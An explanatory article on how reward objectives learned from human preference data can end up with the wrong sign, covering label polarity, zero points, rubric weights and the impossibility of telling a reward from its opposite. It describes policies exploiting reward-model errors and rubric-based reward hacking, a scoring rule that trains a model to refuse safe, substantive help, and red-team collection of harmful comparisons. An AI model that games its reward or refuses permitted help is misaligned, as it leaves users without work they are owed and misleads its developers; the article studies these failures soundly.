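# Sign and specification of reward objectives learned from preference data

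## What a learned reward is, and three things its sign can mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded actions more frequent. In a video game the reward can be the score, but most of what people want from machines has no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A programmer could write a formula over the robot's sensor readings, but a robot that maximises the formula will often do something its owner did not want. The paper's alternative was to have people judge the behaviour and to fit a reward function to their judgements. This method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and became widely known through ChatGPT.

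Researchers call the records of such judgements preference data. When a reward is fitted to these data, they may not determine whether a higher score means a better or a worse outcome, at what score an outcome starts to count as good, or whether a particular property of a response should raise or lower its score. Something else, such as a labelling convention or a line of code, then determines whatever the data leave open.

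### From comparisons to a score

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips of Atari games and simulated robots, each one to two seconds long, and asked them to pick the better clip. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had an obvious formula. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. Workers read a passage from a book and chose the most positive and happy of four continuations by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After 5,000 such choices, workers preferred the retrained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

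Lambert (2025) explains the standard recipe for newcomers in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF). Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions. They collect people's preferences between its responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Then the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy, which for this purpose is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a request. Lambert adds that RLHF is now one of several components in training a chat model, alongside methods that reward answers a program can check. It remains the tool for qualities that people recognise but cannot easily quantify.

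For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the AI company Anthropic had workers chat with a model and, at each turn, pick the more helpful and honest of two responses. Asking for a choice rather than a score was a practical decision. Ziegler and colleagues had found that people could not give fine-grained scores consistently, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on synthetic tasks.

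A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with one small extra layer on top. It takes in a request and a response and outputs a single number, r. To connect that number with the choices in the data, developers rely on an assumption from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It states that the chance of a person choosing response A over response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

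P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the person picks the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates how often the stronger one wins. Bai and colleagues convert one point of reward-model score to about 174 Elo points.

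Fitting the scores then comes down to making the recorded choices probable. For each comparison the training program computes a loss, a number that it tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model gives both responses the same score, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the chosen response is one point ahead and rises to 1.31 if it is one point behind. Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected response being preferred. That probability is 0.27 when the chosen response is one point ahead and 0.73 when it is one point behind. It is close to zero for pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so those pairs barely change the model.

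Bai and colleagues checked the predicted percentages against comparisons kept out of training. Reward models trained only on helpfulness judgements were very well calibrated, so a predicted 73% preference was about 73% in practice. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmfulness judgements were slightly under-confident. This is a good result for such a simple assumption, but it holds for responses like those in the data, and the team also found that calibration worsened at high scores. A 73% preference also doesn't show whether every annotator wavers or about a quarter of them firmly hold the opposite view, since the same score fits both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions against reading the Bradley–Terry model as a claim that human values are "literally scalar or logistic", and treats it as a local approximation to a messier process.

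### From a score to a policy

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step would be to train the policy for the highest score it can get. In practice developers subtract a penalty, and the quantity they maximise, averaged over requests, is

r − β·KL(π ‖ ρ)

Here π is the policy, ρ is the model it started from, and β is a number that the developers choose. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from ρ. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under π to its probability under ρ, averaged over many responses written by π. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability.

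The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only for the kind of text it has learned from. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their workers judged only style.

The penalty is not always enough. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts, and two runs of their smallest model drifted unusually far from the starting point. Both runs scored higher than the others on the full objective, including the penalty. But their summaries contained long strings of words with no spaces between them, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose them over human-written summaries less than 20%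 of the time.

How hard the reward pulls depends on β. Ziegler and colleagues give the policy that would maximise the objective exactly:

π(response) ∝ ρ(response) · e^(r/β)

Take two responses that are equally likely at the start and differ by one point of score. With β = 1, the optimal policy makes the better-scoring one 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.05, the value that Huang and colleagues used, the ratio is e^20, or about 485 million to one. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty. Real training stops short of the exact optimum (Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap after two million samples), but it pushes the policy in the same direction. The policy can therefore come to favour one response nearly every time, even though more than a quarter of individual judgements would favour the other,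 and if the sign of the difference is wrong, training amplifies that error just as much.

### Three responses to one request

Suppose someone asks a chat model for help planning a bank robbery, one of the harmful goals that Bai and colleagues mention. The model could give a *harmful answer*, with a workable plan. It could give a *refusal*, such as "I can't answer that." Or it could give a *substantive safe answer*, which withholds the plan and discusses who would get hurt, what has brought the person to this point, and where someone in money trouble can find help. Bai and colleagues informally called a model that would respond in this last way the "hostage negotiator".

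Developers now treat the gap between a refusal and a substantive safe answer as a practical concern. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reviews a growing body of research on getting models to offer explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and increases with helpfulness, including indirect help such as a safe redirection.

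A toy scoring rule shows what can go wrong with the sign of a reward. Each response scores 0 or 1 for harm and 0 or 1 for substance. The harmful answer is a workable plan, so it has both. The refusal has neither, and the safe answer has only substance. Suppose the designers mean to subtract 4 points for harm and add 2 for substance. These numbers are invented, and each of the last three rows changes one thing.

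| Scoring rule | Harmful answer | Refusal | Substantive safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended: −4·harm + 2·substance | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Direction reversed: every score times −1 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Zero point moved: 1 added to every score | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Weight on substance reversed: −4·harm − 2·substance | −6 | 0 | −2 |

**Direction** is whether the learned objective is R, which the designers intended, or its opposite, −R. The opposite objective draws the same distinctions as R but reverses the ranking, so training on it makes the harmful answer the most likely of the three. A bug at OpenAI once flipped the sign of a reward, and the model produced what OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls "maximally bad output".

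**Zero point** is the score that separates outcomes counted as good from outcomes counted as bad. The intended rule scores a refusal 0, while the shifted rule scores it +1 and so counts it as good. Both rules predict that a person prefers the safe answer to the refusal 88% of the time, because the difference between the two scores is 2 in both rows. The best policy is also the same, because adding one point to every score multiplies every response's weight by the same factor. Christiano and colleagues noted that their data did not determine the rewards' zero point, so they normalised the average to zero.

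Huang and colleagues instead shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. One of those summaries scores −1.66, which means it scored below the average reference summary, not that it is bad. The position of zero starts to matter once a developer mixes learned scores with fixed ones. Ziegler and colleagues gave a flat −1 to any continuation that lacked a full stop in the right place. This was a penalty on their scale, where the starting model's continuations averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If they had shifted the learned scores down by five points and kept the −1, those continuations would have averaged −5, and the −1 would have rewarded leaving out the full stop.

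A **feature weight** is the signed amount by which one property of a response changes its score. In the last row of the table, the weight on harm is what the designers intended, and the harmful answer still ranks last. But substance now lowers the score by two points, so the refusal scores higher than the safe answer, and a policy trained on this rule learns to refuse. It would be wrong to call this reward "reversed", and multiplying it by −1 would make matters much worse, because the harmful answer would then rank first.

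Someone who says that a reward has the wrong sign may mean any of these three things, and evidence about one need not bear on the others. The difference matters most for data about harm. To collect data on harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked workers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then mark the *more harmful* of its two responses. A developer can treat the unmarked response as the chosen one and fit a reward with the same formula and loss as before. But every judgement in the data identifies the more harmful response, so it is unclear what the model has learned about good ones.

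## How datasets record what is wanted and what is not

When a worker compares two responses, the data file keeps a mark beside one of them. The mark can mean that the worker liked that response or disliked it, depending on the question the worker was answering. Label polarity is the convention for whether the mark indicates the wanted response or the unwanted one. Either convention works as long as everyone who later handles the data knows which one applies. Developers have used both, sometimes in the same paper.

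### Pairs of responses

The most familiar kind of record holds a request and two responses, one in a "chosen" field and the other in a "rejected" field. The sign depends only on which response is in which field. The training program raises the score of the response in the chosen field, so swapping the two fields throughout a dataset makes the same program learn the same scores with the opposite sign.

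In Anthropic's harm comparisons, workers marked the more harmful of two responses, so the labels had to be swapped to make the less harmful response the preferred one. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how the company collected the comparisons. The red team, whose job was to find the system's faults by deliberately attacking it, consisted of 324 crowdworkers in the United States. They chose the topics of their attacks and decided for themselves what counted as "harmful". Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and the published dataset covers 38,961 attacks.

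Workers were asked to pick the worse response because their choice, besides being recorded, determined how the conversation went on. Bai and colleagues explain that it continued from whichever response the worker picked. A worker who always picked the more harmful one could lead the model into increasingly harmful behavior, and Anthropic wanted to see how far that could go. Showing two responses also gave workers twice as many chances per turn to catch the model misbehaving.

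Ganguli and colleagues then inverted the clicks by training a model to predict which response the worker had found *less* harmful. They called its output a harmlessness score, so a low score means a harmful response. In one of their safeguards, a language model wrote 16 responses, the harmlessness model ranked them, and the worker saw only the top two. Without the inversion, this safeguard would have shown the worker the two most harmful responses.

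The study also used a scale on which a higher number is worse, the opposite of its harmlessness score. At the end of each conversation, the workers rated from 0 to 4 how successful they had been at making the assistant say something bad. The researchers plot the two measures side by side, so they have to explain in the caption which direction is better for each.

Bai and colleagues let workers indicate how strongly they preferred one response, but used this only to discard the weakest preferences. They gave the rest equal weight and included no ties. They kept only which response was preferred in each comparison, so anyone who gets the polarity wrong will mistake the rejected response for the preferred one.

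*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, uses the opposite convention for its harm data. Annotators ranked the same pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Papers in this field usually write the two responses as y_w and y_l, for "win" and "lose". In the helpfulness data, y_w is the response that better addresses the request, but in the harm data it is the more harmful response.

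The word "winner" can be confusing here. In the paper's example, someone asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while Response B complies and is more complete and better organised. B is therefore the "winner" in both datasets, in one because it is more helpful in the narrow sense and in the other because it is more dangerous.

The convention causes no problem in this system, because Dai and colleagues use the harm data to fit a cost model, whose score is meant to rise with harm. The sign changes later, when they train the policy to keep the cost down. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) writes this step as a single formula, r − λc, where r is the helpfulness reward, c is the cost and λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily harm counts. The minus sign makes harm count against a response, as inverting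 the clicks did at Anthropic. The paper also uses y_w ≻ y_l to mean that people prefer y_w when it introduces ordinary reward models, but that y_l is safer when it introduces cost models.

Reward measures helpfulness, and cost measures harmfulness. A model trained only on ordinary preferences had the highest average reward (6.16) and the highest average cost (12.45) of the five models, so it was both the most helpful and the most harmful. The model from *Safe RLHF* had an average reward of 0.39 and an average cost of −11.64.

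*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) kept the Peking notation for a much larger collection of 166,800 comparisons. If a developer put each y_w from the harm comparisons, which is the more harmful response, in the "chosen" field of an ordinary reward-model program, the program would run without errors and train the model to reward harm.

### Single responses with a label

A record can also be a single response with a verdict on it. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed a training method for data in which each verdict is either desirable or undesirable. They argue that companies can collect these verdicts faster and more cheaply than comparisons.

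In this method the label decides which way round a subtraction goes. Let r be the same logarithm of a probability ratio that the KL penalty averages, which is positive if training has made the response more likely. Let z be a reference value that reflects how far the policy has moved overall. Training tries to make the following quantity large (leaving aside a weight that the developer can set for each label):

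- for a desirable response, σ(β(r − z))
- for an undesirable response, σ(β(z − r))

The first expression increases as the response becomes more likely, and the second decreases. Changing a record's label swaps one expression for the other, which reverses the direction in which the record pushes the policy.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried an even cruder signal, giving every chosen response in ordinary comparisons a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, with no reward model. This worked as well as direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on whole pairs, for every model they tested except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. Evidently, the sign alone can provide much of the information training needs, if it is attached to the right responses.

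Most public datasets contain pairs, so the researchers had to break them up. They treated every chosen response as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable, which they call a naive assumption. This turns a relative judgement into an absolute one that nobody made. For the bank-robbery request, the same refusal is labelled desirable when paired with the harmful answer, which is worse, and undesirable when paired with the substantive safe answer, which is better. If both responses in a pair contain a workable plan, one of them is still labelled desirable.

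KTO nevertheless matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples and gave each remaining one about 13 times the weight of an undesirable one, and KTO still outperformed DPO. This suggests that training can tolerate many labels that would be wrong if taken literally, but good results do not make those labels a reliable record of which responses people find acceptable.

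Safety labels come closer to recording what is wanted and what is not, because annotators judge each response on its own. Dai and colleagues had annotators label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Both responses in a pair can therefore be safe, or both unsafe. In the data, a harmful response is labeled +1 and a harmless one −1, the reverse of the signs in the KTO experiment.

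The meaning of "positive" also varies between papers. For Ethayarajh and colleagues, a positive example is a desirable one. Ji and colleagues used their safety labels to train a filter for dangerous conversations, and its positive class is the *unsafe* items, just as a positive medical test indicates disease. The filter's recall of 0.94 means that it caught 94% of the unsafe items, and its false-positive rate of about 8% is the share of safe items that it flagged by mistake.

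### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria written for one particular request. A language model checks the response against each criterion, and the results add up to a score that can serve as a reward. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from 2025, doctors wrote the criteria and gave each one between −10 and 10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that the grading model answers yes or no for each criterion. A "yes" on a criterion with positive points earns them, while a "yes" on one with negative points means that the undesirable behaviour is present and subtracts them. The score is the total divided by the highest number of points a response could earn, and it is negative when a response loses more points than it earns.

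An invented rubric for a question about chest pain gives 8 points for telling the person to call an ambulance, 4 points for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −6 points for recommending a prescription drug without asking about allergies. The best possible total is 12. A response that asks how long the pain has lasted but also recommends the drug without asking about allergies gets (4 − 6)/12, or −17%. The same response without the drug recommendation gets 4/12, or 33%.

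*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses a format with no negative weights. Each criterion instead has a second entry that determines whether the program keeps the verdict (0) or reverses it (1). The drug criterion would have a weight of 6 and an entry of 1, so avoiding the drug would earn 6 points. The program would then subtract 6 from every total, making the final scores the same as with a weight of −6.

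*V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models that answer questions about images, encodes the sign in the wording of its criteria. Its "pitfall" criteria describe avoiding a mistake, along the lines of "does not recommend a drug before asking about allergies", so a score of 1 is always good. A confirmed mistake cancels all the credit the response earned elsewhere, rather than subtracting points.

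The table applies these formats to the two chest-pain responses. In the third row, someone mistakenly entered 0 instead of 1 for the drug criterion.

| How the rubric treats the drug criterion | Response recommends the drug | Response leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| −6 points | −17% | 33% |
| Weight 6, verdict turned round | −17% | 33% |
| Weight 6, verdict used as it stands by mistake | 56% | 22% |
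| Worded as avoidance, with cancellation | 0% | 33% |

The first two rows differ only in how they record points. The last row treats mistakes differently, because good advice elsewhere can offset a loss of 6 points but not a cancellation. The error in the third row reverses the sign of one feature weight. That rubric still rewards calling an ambulance and asking about the pain, so a quick look at the scores might not reveal that it also rewards reckless prescribing.

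Even when every sign is right, rubrics tend to reward what an answer includes far more than what it leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, across 12,956 rubric items for 500 requests, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded the absence of something. It suggests this is because a rubric's author can list what an answer should contain, but can hardly list every way it might be bloated, overconfident or subtly false. Training on such a reward mostly teaches a model to include more. In the study, the share of presence criteria that models satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% after training, while the share of absence criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

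### Written principles

In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic proposed, developers write principles that a language model uses to judge responses. They express the sign in ordinary English, by writing a principle that favors either more of something good or less of something bad. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined in *C3AI* whether this choice matters.

Researchers collected rules from AI research and psychology and turned them into 185 principles that begin "Choose the response that". They then took 1,800 conversations from human preference datasets. For each of the 333,000 pairings of a conversation with a principle, the language model Llama-3-8B picked one of two responses, and the researchers checked whether people had preferred the same one. Positively framed principles, such as choosing the "most reliable" response, matched people's choices better than negatively framed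 ones, such as choosing the "least unreliable".

Those two instructions are logically equivalent. The second has two negations that cancel, and a judge that misses one will choose the wrong response. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened. It also tested how a fairly small language model interprets principles, so a larger model or a human judge might be less sensitive to the phrasing.

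The pattern reversed after training. In a safety case study, Kyrychenko and colleagues found that models trained on a constitution followed negatively framed principles well but struggled with positive ones. A plausible reason is that a model can obey "do not disclose personal information" by leaving something out, whereas "be more reliable" requires it to know more. In the rubric study, by contrast, models improved on what should be present but not on what should be absent, though nine-tenths of the reward came from criteria about what should be present. So there is no general rule that models learn one kind of instruction better than the other. People who write principles also can't assume that a trained model will follow a phrasing because it helps a judge agree with people.

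One of the datasets in this experiment was Anthropic's harmlessness data, which Kyrychenko and colleagues use as a record of what people choose when they want a harmless conversation. The workers who produced it had clicked on the harmful responses. Using the data this way is legitimate if someone inverted the labels afterwards, but the field name "chosen" doesn't show whether this happened.

### Asking for the worse response

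Inverting a click assumes that a person asked "which is worse?" would pick the response they didn't pick when asked "which is better?". This seems to follow logically when they must choose between two responses, since the one that isn't worse must be better, but people may not actually answer the two questions that way.

The Bradley–Terry model gives an exact condition. Suppose that people who look for the worse response follow the same model as people who look for the better one, but with every score negated. Then

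P(A marked worse) = σ(−r(A) − (−r(B))) = σ(r(B) − r(A)) = 1 − P(A over B)

In any pair of responses, the percentage of people who call one response better and the percentage who call it worse should add up to 100%. If 88% call the safe answer better than the refusal, for example, 12% should call it worse. A developer could test this by showing the same pairs to two groups of workers, asking one group which response is better and the other which is worse.

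The condition extends to longer lists, where the chance that someone picks a response as the best is proportional to e^r and the chance that they pick it as the worst is proportional to e^(−r). The three responses to the bank-robbery request have intended scores of −2 for the harmful answer, 0 for the refusal and +2 for the safe answer. Out of 1,000 people asked for the best, about 867 would pick the safe answer, 117 the refusal and 16 the harmful answer. If they were asked for the worst, about 867 would pick the harmful answer, 117 the refusal and 16 the safe answer. With enough data, both questions lead to the same scores, but asking for the worst is an inefficient way to learn about the top of the scale, even when people behave exactly as the model assumes. Only 133 of the 1,000 "worst" picks help to settle whether the refusal or the safe answer is better, compared with 984 of the "best"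 picks.

Choosing the worse response may not be the reverse of choosing the better one. Suppose people look mainly for strengths when asked which response is better, and mainly for faults when asked which is worse. One response is bland, with no strengths or faults, and scores 0 under both questions. The other is very informative but somewhat dangerous. People asked for the better response give it 4 points for information and subtract 2 for danger, so it leads by 2 and 88% of them pick it. People asked for the worse response give it only 2 points for information and subtract 4 for danger, so it trails by 2 and 88% of them pick it too. If the two questions were exact opposites, these percentages would add up to 100%, but they add up to 176%. A reward learned from the "better" clicks would therefore rank the informative response higher, while one learned from inverted "worse" clicks would rank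 the bland response higher. The wording of the question changes the sign of the learned preference even though no worker has made a mistake.

These numbers are invented, but psychologists have long known that equivalent questions can get different answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recall two classic findings. People choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. They may also pick A over B in a direct choice but rate B higher. Neither finding directly concerns "better" and "worse", so they make a mismatch plausible but don't show that one exists in preference data.

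Anthropic's data cannot show whether judgements of what people want are the reverse of judgements of what they don't want. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harm judgements in separate conversations, so no pair of responses was judged on both. The two judgements also concern different qualities. The opposite of "more harmful" is "less harmful", and a response can be less harmful without being better in any other way.

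The company had tried the reverse question in early versions of the experiment, when workers had to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and then pick the *least* harmful response. Bai and colleagues report in a footnote that workers sometimes found this confusing and that it often led to errors in the data. Workers who had spent several minutes coaxing the model into misbehaving then had to choose the response in which it misbehaved least. The errors may therefore reflect a clash between the worker's goal and the question, rather than a general difficulty with the word "least". In either case, the polarity of a question affects how many labels are wrong, and inverting the labels afterwards cannot correct those errors.

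The response a worker picked determined how the conversation continued, so the helpfulness data tend to move towards better responses and the red-team data towards worse ones. A developer can reverse the label on any pair, but the dataset still won't contain the conversation that would have followed if the worker had picked the other response. Bai and colleagues believe that this made it harder to train models that were both helpful and harmless. They advise others to have workers mostly choose the response that takes the conversation in a good direction.

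### When the wording moves the judgement

So far we have treated the worker's opinion of the content as fixed and changed only the question. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether that opinion changes when the same content is worded differently. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. Among requests rated by the same annotators, the researchers found three pairs that they judged to mean the same thing in different words.

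In the most extreme case, both requests were about raising a nuclear reactor's output by interfering with its boron controls. The first involved overriding the controls and ignoring alarms, and the second involved maximising power while suppressing the automatic shutdown. One annotator rated the first request 100 and the second 0, the largest difference the scale allows, although the danger was essentially the same.

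Such extremes were not typical. Over the 281 ratings of equivalent pairs, 70.8% differed by no more than 15 points, 12.5% by 16 to 30 points and 16.7% by more than 30. For four other pairs, in which one request was clearly more harmful than the other, annotators got the order wrong by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases. Seven pairs of requests are a narrow basis for a general estimate, and the two reactor requests are arguably not quite equivalent, since "maximising power" sounds more like an engineering goal. Still, a difference of more than 30 points in one case out of six is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation in ratings.

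The less consistent half of annotators also rated requests as less harmful than the more consistent half did, by about 13 points on average. Averaging over more people will not cancel out errors that all lean towards leniency. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed in 18.6% of cases. They leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered data would be any better.

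Comparisons offer some protection here because both responses answer the same request. If the request's wording makes the subject sound more or less alarming, the effect on the two responses may largely cancel. But differences in how the responses themselves are worded still affect the comparison. A dangerous plan in dry technical language can look milder than a clumsy but harmless joke, and the worker's click will record that impression as a preference.

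## Direction: can the data tell an objective from its opposite?

Suppose someone finds a file of comparisons with no record of which label means "preferred". Even with plenty of data, whether they can work this out from the choices alone depends on what they assume about the people who made the choices.

### When the choices fix the direction

The Bradley–Terry model has a more general form with one extra constant:

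P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here β measures how sensitive a person's choices are to differences in score. (The coefficient of the KL penalty is also written β, but it is a different quantity.) Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call it the rationality constant. At β = 0 a person picks at random, and as β grows they get closer to always picking the higher-scoring option. The usual reward-model loss omits β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

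If β is known, it is easy to work back from choices to scores. The log-odds of a choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, gives the score difference directly:

log [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = β(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose 88% of people pick the substantive safe answer over the refusal. The logarithm of the odds, 88 to 12, is about 2, so with β = 1 the safe answer is two points ahead. If only 12% picked it, it would be two points behind. The developer doesn't need to know the size of β to get the direction, because in the 88% case the safe answer would lead by four points with β = 0.5 and by one point with β = 2. So if people choose by this model and β is positive, a developer with enough comparisons can tell an objective from its opposite.

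People's inconsistency makes the data more informative. If β were infinite, everyone would pick the safe answer, and the data would show which of the two responses ranks higher but not how far apart their rewards are. Chan and colleagues prove that noisy choices of this kind can carry far more information about a reward than perfectly rational ones.

### The same choices from opposite scores

Nothing in the formula prevents β from being negative. A person with β = −1 picks the worse response as reliably as a person with β = 1 picks the better one. If the scores change sign too, the two minus signs cancel:

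σ(−β(−r(A) − (−r(B)))) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

The table gives the share of people who would pick the safe answer over the refusal.

| Scores of the safe answer and the refusal | β = 1 | β = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended: +2 and 0 | 88% | 12% |
| Reversed: −2 and 0 | 12% | 88% |

The pairs (r, β) and (−r, −β) give every choice the same probability, so more comparisons would support both equally. Testing on comparisons kept out of training doesn't help either. The calibration check by Bai and colleagues would have given the same result with reversed scores and a negative β. The direction therefore depends on the assumption that β is positive. In a typical training program, someone makes this assumption by deciding which response goes in the "chosen" field, without writing it down as a number.

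Having several annotators adds information, but it doesn't help tell an objective from its opposite. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proposes a method that learns a reward model together with a trust value for each annotator, which works like a personal β. If the value is positive, the method takes the annotator's choices as they stand. If it is near zero, the method gives them little weight. If it is negative, the method inverts them, so an annotator who systematically picks the worse option can still contribute useful data.

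Suppose two annotators nearly always agree and a third nearly always picks the opposite. The data can't show which side is right, because trust values of +1, +1 and −1 with the reward r fit the choices exactly as well as −1, −1 and +1 with −r. The paper acknowledges this ambiguity and states that its method selects the correct sign if a majority of the annotators is reliable. That condition is reasonable when a few people have misread the instructions or are answering maliciously. It fails if the instructions themselves contained the mistake, because the method would then treat the reliable minority as unreliable.

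### The general argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem extends well beyond one formula. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's reward from their behavior, without asking them for judgments.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that behaviour has two sources, a reward R and a planner p. The reward represents what the person wants. The planner represents everything that turns wants into actions, including the person's reasoning, knowledge and biases. Applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour, p(R), which is all an observer sees. They even assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so the problem isn't a shortage of data.

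For every planner p they then define a negated planner, −p, which does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward. In symbols, (−p)(R) = p(−R). Applying the negated planner to the negated reward gives

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

A person who wants something and pursues it sensibly behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and consistently acts against that goal. The Bradley–Terry case is an example, where the planner p has β and the planner −p has −β.

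The perverse explanation seems far-fetched, but Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, can't be relied on to exclude the opposite reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Turning a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R) takes only a double negation, so the two programs are about equally long in any reasonable programming language.

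The two pairs are only about equally long, and a small difference in length could matter. If each extra bit of program halves a theory's probability, ten extra bits make the negated pair about a thousand times less probable. But the argument gives no reason to think that the sensible pair has the shorter program, because the same operation also turns (−p, −R) back into (p, R). "Maximise this reward" is no simpler than "minimise this cost", and developers of safety-trained models write both. If the difference in length depends on whether a programming language has a shorter word for maximum or minimum, it has nothing to do with the person.

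Armstrong and Mindermann also make the more ambitious claim that any reward fits any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Such a planner, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, describes a person who wants nothing but still behaves as observed. They show that this pair is among the simplest that fit. They then argue that any pair people would find reasonable is more complex, because it has to specify which habits count as biases and how strong each one is. This last step is a conjecture supported by mostly qualitative arguments, but the result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on it.

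Other ambiguities in reward learning are milder. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Watching a fully rational person act in enough different environments removes some further uncertainty. But the ambiguity between R and −R remains in any number of environments, and a system that picks the wrong one will work against the person it is meant to serve.

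### Normative assumptions

Choosing between an objective and its opposite requires an assumption about the reward or the planner that nobody can deduce from observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and say it lets a program focus on good explanations of behaviour. They connect the need for one to David Hume's point that no description of what *is* implies what *ought* to be.

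"β is positive" is a normative assumption that settles only one yes-or-no question. Recovering the rest of what people want takes many more such assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give as examples that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, that this is not a good thing, and that moral values matter more than matters of taste. They conclude that a machine can't learn human values without supervision, and that normative assumptions serve as the labelled examples. They add that programmers may put such assumptions into a system without realising it, for instance when they correct "obvious" errors. Naming a data field "chosen" seems to be another way of doing this.

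The theorem is consistent with people's wants being knowable. People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond simplicity.

Assuming that a person is competent does not always settle the direction of their reward, because their choices also depend on their beliefs. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, a very strong hand. Bob can win only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and the stronger hand wins the money. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign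 that he has the winning cards. The two rewards are exact opposites here, but Alice is acting rationally either way.

Most people would consider the question settled if they saw how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, but point out that drawing this conclusion already requires many normative assumptions about her.

### The same click with two meanings

Preference data about harm contain practical cases like the poker hand. For example, a member of Anthropic's red team sees a workable plan for a bank robbery next to a refusal and clicks on the plan.

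The worker may want people to have such plans. In that case the plan scores +2 for the worker, the refusal scores 0, and β is 1. Or the worker may think the plan is dreadful but be following an instruction to mark the more harmful response. Then the plan scores −2, the refusal scores 0, and the instruction effectively makes β equal to −1. In both cases the chance of a click on the plan is 88%, and the two workers' click probabilities would also match on every other pair. A worker who doesn't care what the model writes and follows the instructions only to be paid could produce the same clicks.

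The click alone is therefore poor evidence of what the worker wants, but with the instruction it is good evidence of which response the worker considers more harmful, which is all a developer needs. The instruction is in the task description, and if the clicks were separated from that description, no statistical analysis of them could recover the instruction.

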